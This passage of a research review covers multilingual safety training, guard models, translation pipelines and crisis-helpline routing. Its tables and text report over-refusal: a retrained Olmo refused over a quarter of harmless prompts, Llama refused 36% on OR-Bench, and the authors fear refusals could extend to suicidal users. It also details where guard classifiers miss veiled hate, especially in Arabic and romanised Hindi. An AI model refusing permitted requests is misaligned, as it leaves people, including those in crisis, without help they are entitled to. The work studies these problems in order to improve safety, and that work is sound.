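| β | A scaling factor that the researchers choose |
| hₑ | The model's activation at the end of the English prompt |
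| h₀ | The same activation in the frozen copy |

The first part pulls the Swahili gap towards the English one. When β is 1 and the gaps are 1.5 in English and 0.1 in Swahili, this part is 1.96. It falls to 0.25 if training raises the Swahili gap to 1.0, but rises again if the Swahili gap goes above 1.5, whereas DPO always rewards a stronger preference for the safe reply.

The second part keeps the model's handling of English close to the original. Without it, Llama became slightly safer, but its average score on a test of general conversation fell from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10.

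Zhao and colleagues needed only 100 English prompts with their replies, which they put through Google Translate to get 700 examples in seven languages. These are Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe-response rates on MultiJail, with ordinary DPO on the same data for comparison:

| Language | Before | After DPO | After MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
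| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |

The gap between English and Bengali shrank from 35 points to 10. DPO barely changed the Swahili rate, while MPO cut it by more than two thirds. Gemma 2 9B, which was safer to begin with, improved less. Its average across the six languages fell from 11% to 7%, and its Bengali rate only from 20% to 17%.

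MPO requires a language in which the model is already safe. When Zhao's team used Bengali as the target instead of English, Llama's average unsafe rate rose from 32% to 58%. English would also be a doubtful target for the Grok models that did worst in English.

The trained models kept nearly all their general knowledge, and their school mathematics scores rose in languages other than English. But neither test includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, so these results don't show whether the models became too cautious. The main results also cover only languages that were in the training data.

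### Results in languages left out of training

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed even less data in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*. They trained the model on safe and unsafe answers in English only, but also showed it the prompts in nine other languages. A second penalty pushed the model to represent all ten versions of a prompt the same way.

To calculate that penalty, they take the activation at the end of each version, simplify it and scale it to the same length. This gives ten arrows. If all ten point the same way, a single direction describes them completely. If they point in different directions, it takes several. A standard calculation gives a number σ₁ for the strength of the main direction, and σ₂, σ₃ and so on for the others. The penalty is

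L = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

where the sum covers every direction and τ controls how sharply the penalty favours the strongest one. The penalty shrinks as σ₁ grows relative to the rest. The idea is that if a Swahili prompt produces nearly the same activation as its English original, the model should refuse it in the same way.

MultiJail includes five languages that Bu's team left out of training. These are the unsafe-response rates for Qwen 2.5 7B:

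| Language | In training? | Before | English-only DPO | DPO with the second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 7.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Bengali | Yes | 33.0% | 17.8% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | Yes | 30.8% | 25.1% | 0.6% |
| Italian | No | 9.5% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Javanese | No | 10.2% | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| Korean | No | 5.7% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Thai | No | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Vietnamese | No | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

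The method clearly carried over to the five omitted languages. But Qwen was already fairly safe in them, and English-only training had removed more than half of the remaining problem. Only one of the five, Javanese, is a low-resource language. A stronger test would leave out languages like Bengali and Swahili, in which Qwen's safety was poor before training.

Another concern is how the answers were graded. Bu and colleagues also retested MPO on a second set of prompts, and the trained Qwen model gave safe answers to only 4% of those in Swahili. On MultiJail, the same model gave unsafe answers to just 0.3% of the Swahili prompts. The results probably differ because one test counts incoherent or irrelevant answers as failures and the other doesn't. The MPO study counted only meaningful refusals as safe on MultiJail, and it reports an unsafe rate of 20% for Gemma 2 9B in Bengali before training.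 Bu and colleagues report 7% for the same model, language and prompts, so the two teams' results can't be compared directly.

The second penalty also had mixed effects on general knowledge. Qwen's average score across many languages fell from 55% to 53%, while Gemma's rose from 49% to 55%. Bu's team applied the penalty at the model's last layer, where it improved safety most, although applying it at a middle layer preserved more knowledge.

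*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes another method that does not need answers in each language. It uses only the XSafety prompts, in ten languages, and no answers from outside the model.

### More refusals and weaker mathematics

*How I Aligned Your Model* examines the side effects more fully, because it pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones built from the same templates. The researchers trained small open models on refusals and useful answers in 44 languages, first with supervised tuning and then with DPO. They tested safety and over-refusal in 60 languages, and tested mathematics on a standard set of school problems in English.

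| Model and stage | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| After supervised tuning | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| After DPO as well | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| After supervised tuning | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| After DPO as well | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Apertus 8B, before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
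| After supervised tuning | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| After DPO as well | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |

After supervised tuning, Olmo was much safer but refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. DPO then reversed most of the extra refusals in Llama and all of them in Apertus, but only about a third of them in Olmo. It restored almost none of the lost mathematical ability. The researchers suspect that the ordinary examples they mixed in partly caused that loss, in which case better examples might prevent it.

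Llama looks worse on OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal. Its refusal rate was 5% before training, 36% after supervised tuning and 25% after DPO. The researchers' judge classified about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so a perfect model would refuse some of them, but the trained Llama probably still refuses too much.

Krasnodębska and colleagues found smaller losses in performance when they retrained Llama in up to 12 European languages. Scores for general knowledge mostly fell by less than one percentage point. However, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers became less fluent and less correct, and they worsened more in languages such as Latvian and Slovenian than in German or Spanish.

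### Guard models trained on translations

A guard model is an attractive way to cover a language in which a chatbot is weak, because a developer can add one without retraining the chatbot. Meta's Llama Guard supports eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety tests for Polish. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard covers 119.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used 1.91 million training examples. About 77% are machine translations of an English dataset, and each keeps the label of its English original. The rest are real conversations between people and chatbots, and GPT-4o labelled them. Speakers of the 16 non-English languages rated a sample of the translations 81 out of 100 on average. Their majority verdict on whether a text was harmful was nearly always the same for the translation as for the original.

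The translations therefore seem to preserve most harmful meanings. But a guard trained on them can learn only what was in the English data, which leaves out the many insults, threats and idioms that exist only in Polish or Hindi.

On harmful requests in its own test set, PolyGuard had an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.68 for Llama Guard 3. The test set is translated from an English source also used for PolyGuard's training data, which gives PolyGuard an advantage. On MultiJail, PolyGuard scored 0.94 in English and 0.86 in the other languages. On XSafety, its score dropped from 0.72 in English to 0.35 in the other languages. Every other guard in the comparison also did badly on the non-English part of XSafety, so the test's labels may explain some of the drop.

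Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe, and companies can choose whether to treat controversial ones as harmful. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on a competing guard, gives the larger Qwen3Guard 91 out of 100 in Arabic and 89 in English when controversial messages count as safe, so there is no gap by that measure. However, the tests behind such scores can be translations. For example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists PolyGuard's test set among those it uses for languages other than English.

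### Who the guards miss and who they flag

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, from October 2026, tested PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard on hate speech that native speakers had written or checked in 11 languages. One part of the test contains hateful statements with no slurs, swearing or open insults, and another contains harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. The table gives results for the larger Qwen3Guard, counting only "unsafe" labels, and for PolyGuard.

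| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| French | 12.1% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 63.0% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 2.9% | 63.9% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

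PolyGuard wrongly flagged more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language tested, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Qwen3Guard missed most of the veiled hate in Arabic and Hindi. Both guards flagged the fewest harmless statements in Hindi, so a company that checked only for false alarms would conclude that they worked best in Hindi.

People who speak up against hate are among the most likely to be wrongly flagged. The small version of Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of replies opposing hate in most of the languages. In English, it also flagged 52% of statements in which people used a slur for their own group in a friendly or proud way.

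Making the guard larger helped in only some languages. The researchers measured how often a guard scored a random hateful statement higher than a random harmless one, which would be 50% for guessing. Across nine of the languages, the average rate was 65% for the small Qwen3Guard and 81% for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%. Native speakers could usually tell the statements apart. Individually, they correctly classified 86% of the Arabic statements and 92% of the Hindi ones, with the hateful and harmless sets given equal weight.

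The developers built these guards to check requests to a chatbot, and detecting hate speech is a different task. The veiled hate speech in each language came from only about 20 sentence templates. All three researchers run or advise Tuteliq, a company that sells another approach to detecting harm, although they didn't test its products. Still, the weakness in Arabic and Latin-letter Hindi is too large to be due to chance.

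A similar weakness would matter in detecting suicide risk, because people often hint at suicidal thoughts without using alarming words. The hate-speech rates may not apply to those messages, but they suggest that developers should test crisis classifiers on indirect messages written by native speakers, including messages in Latin letters where people type that way.

The right balance between false alarms and missed cases also depends on what the product does with a flag. If it blocks the conversation, a false alarm can cut off someone who needs to talk. A false alarm that only adds a helpline banner does very little harm, so a company can make the classifier much more sensitive in that case.

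### Translating into English first

One approach is to translate the user's message into English, the language in which most models and guards are strongest. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes translation as a widely used strategy. A company can use the translation only for the safety check and let the chatbot answer the original message, or it can have the chatbot answer in English and translate the answer back.

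Krasnodębska's team tried the second version, translating with EuroLLM 9B, an open model that covers all 12 of their languages. They gave the models 50 everyday tasks in each language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and another model scored the answers for fluency and correctness. In the lower-resource languages, the 8-billion-parameter models, even Meta's original Llama 3.1, did better with translation than when they answered directly. The 70-billion-parameter models gained little or nothing.

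Translation can make a small model more useful to a Latvian speaker, but this trial didn't measure whether it also makes the model safer. It seems likely to do so for plain requests that translate well, since Llama 3.1 8B was far safer in English than in Latvian on RefusEU. Translation would fail as a safeguard whenever it removed the harmful meaning from a request.

When someone in crisis writes a message, translation may lose the warning sign. A word-for-word translation would turn the Danish phrase about putting down one's clogs into a remark about shoes. A guard that checks both the original and the translation would have two chances to detect the danger, but it would also raise more false alarms.

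Translating the answer back adds a delay, which the trial didn't measure. The system has to generate the whole answer twice, once in each language, plus a translation of the question. In the European trial, the translator was also slightly larger than the small chatbot. A company could hide some of this delay by translating one sentence at a time, but the translator would then have less context. Translating only for the safety check takes less computation because the user's message is usually much shorter than the answer.

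A translated answer can also refer people to a helpline in the wrong country. If the chatbot receives only an English translation of the user's message, it may recommend an American helpline, and the translator will keep the number. To avoid this, the system has to give the chatbot the user's original language and, if possible, their country.

### Choosing a helpline that works

A product can offer crisis help even when the model's answer is poor. It first has to detect that the user is in distress, and then it should choose a helpline by country, since a foreign number may not connect, and by language within that country. Someone also has to check that the helpline still exists, is open at that hour and serves callers in that language.

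Small losses at each step add up. Suppose a product detects 95% of people in crisis who write in English, identifies the right country for 95% of those, and always finds an English-language crisis line. It would help about 90% of them. If it detected 80% of those who write in Telugu, identified the country equally often, and found a Telugu-language line for 90%, it would help only about 68%.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer different helplines in different countries, but a list that covers many countries may not cover many languages. A directory could cover India with a single helpline that takes calls only in English and Hindi. The better helplines, such as the national ones in India and the United States, serve callers in many more languages. A product could show those languages next to the phone number, so that a Telugu speaker in Delhi or a Spanish speaker in Texas knows they can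 get help in their own language.

Google's helpline box improved quickly in German but hardly at all in Hindi. A chatbot company could catch such a difference by running a similar test on its own product every month, with messages written by native speakers instead of a fixed list of search terms.

### Which remedies have evidence for self-harm

The four remedies have very different kinds of evidence behind them:

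| Remedy | What the trials measured | Relevance to self-harm conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training in more languages | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Some test sets include requests about self-harm, but the main results don't separate them |
| Guard models | Detection of harmful requests and hate speech | PolyGuard has a category for suicide and self-harm, but its main scores combine all categories |
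| Translating into English first | Fluency and correctness of short everyday answers | None in the European trial, which had no crisis messages |
| Crisis help in the product | Whether a helpline appears and suits the user's location | Direct, but the comparisons between languages are for search engines |

None of the training trials described here measured whether a model became better at supporting a suicidal person in another language, and training could make that support worse. RefusEU includes suicide and self-harm among its 14 hazards, and its preferred answer to every harmful prompt is a refusal. Refusing is right when someone wants help to harm another person, but a model that overgeneralises from this training might also refuse to talk to someone who says they want to die.

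Guard models carry a similar risk. Labelling a message about suicide as harmful doesn't show whether the user is asking for a method, asking for help or worrying about a friend, and the product needs to respond differently to each.

The clinicians' protocol that Goel and colleagues tested may be the most promising remedy for the conversations themselves, but they did not test it across languages. Testing it on posts that people wrote in Hindi or Arabic would require native speakers to judge the replies, but no retraining. The instructions are also worth testing in both English and the user's language, because a small model may follow them less reliably in a language it handles poorly.
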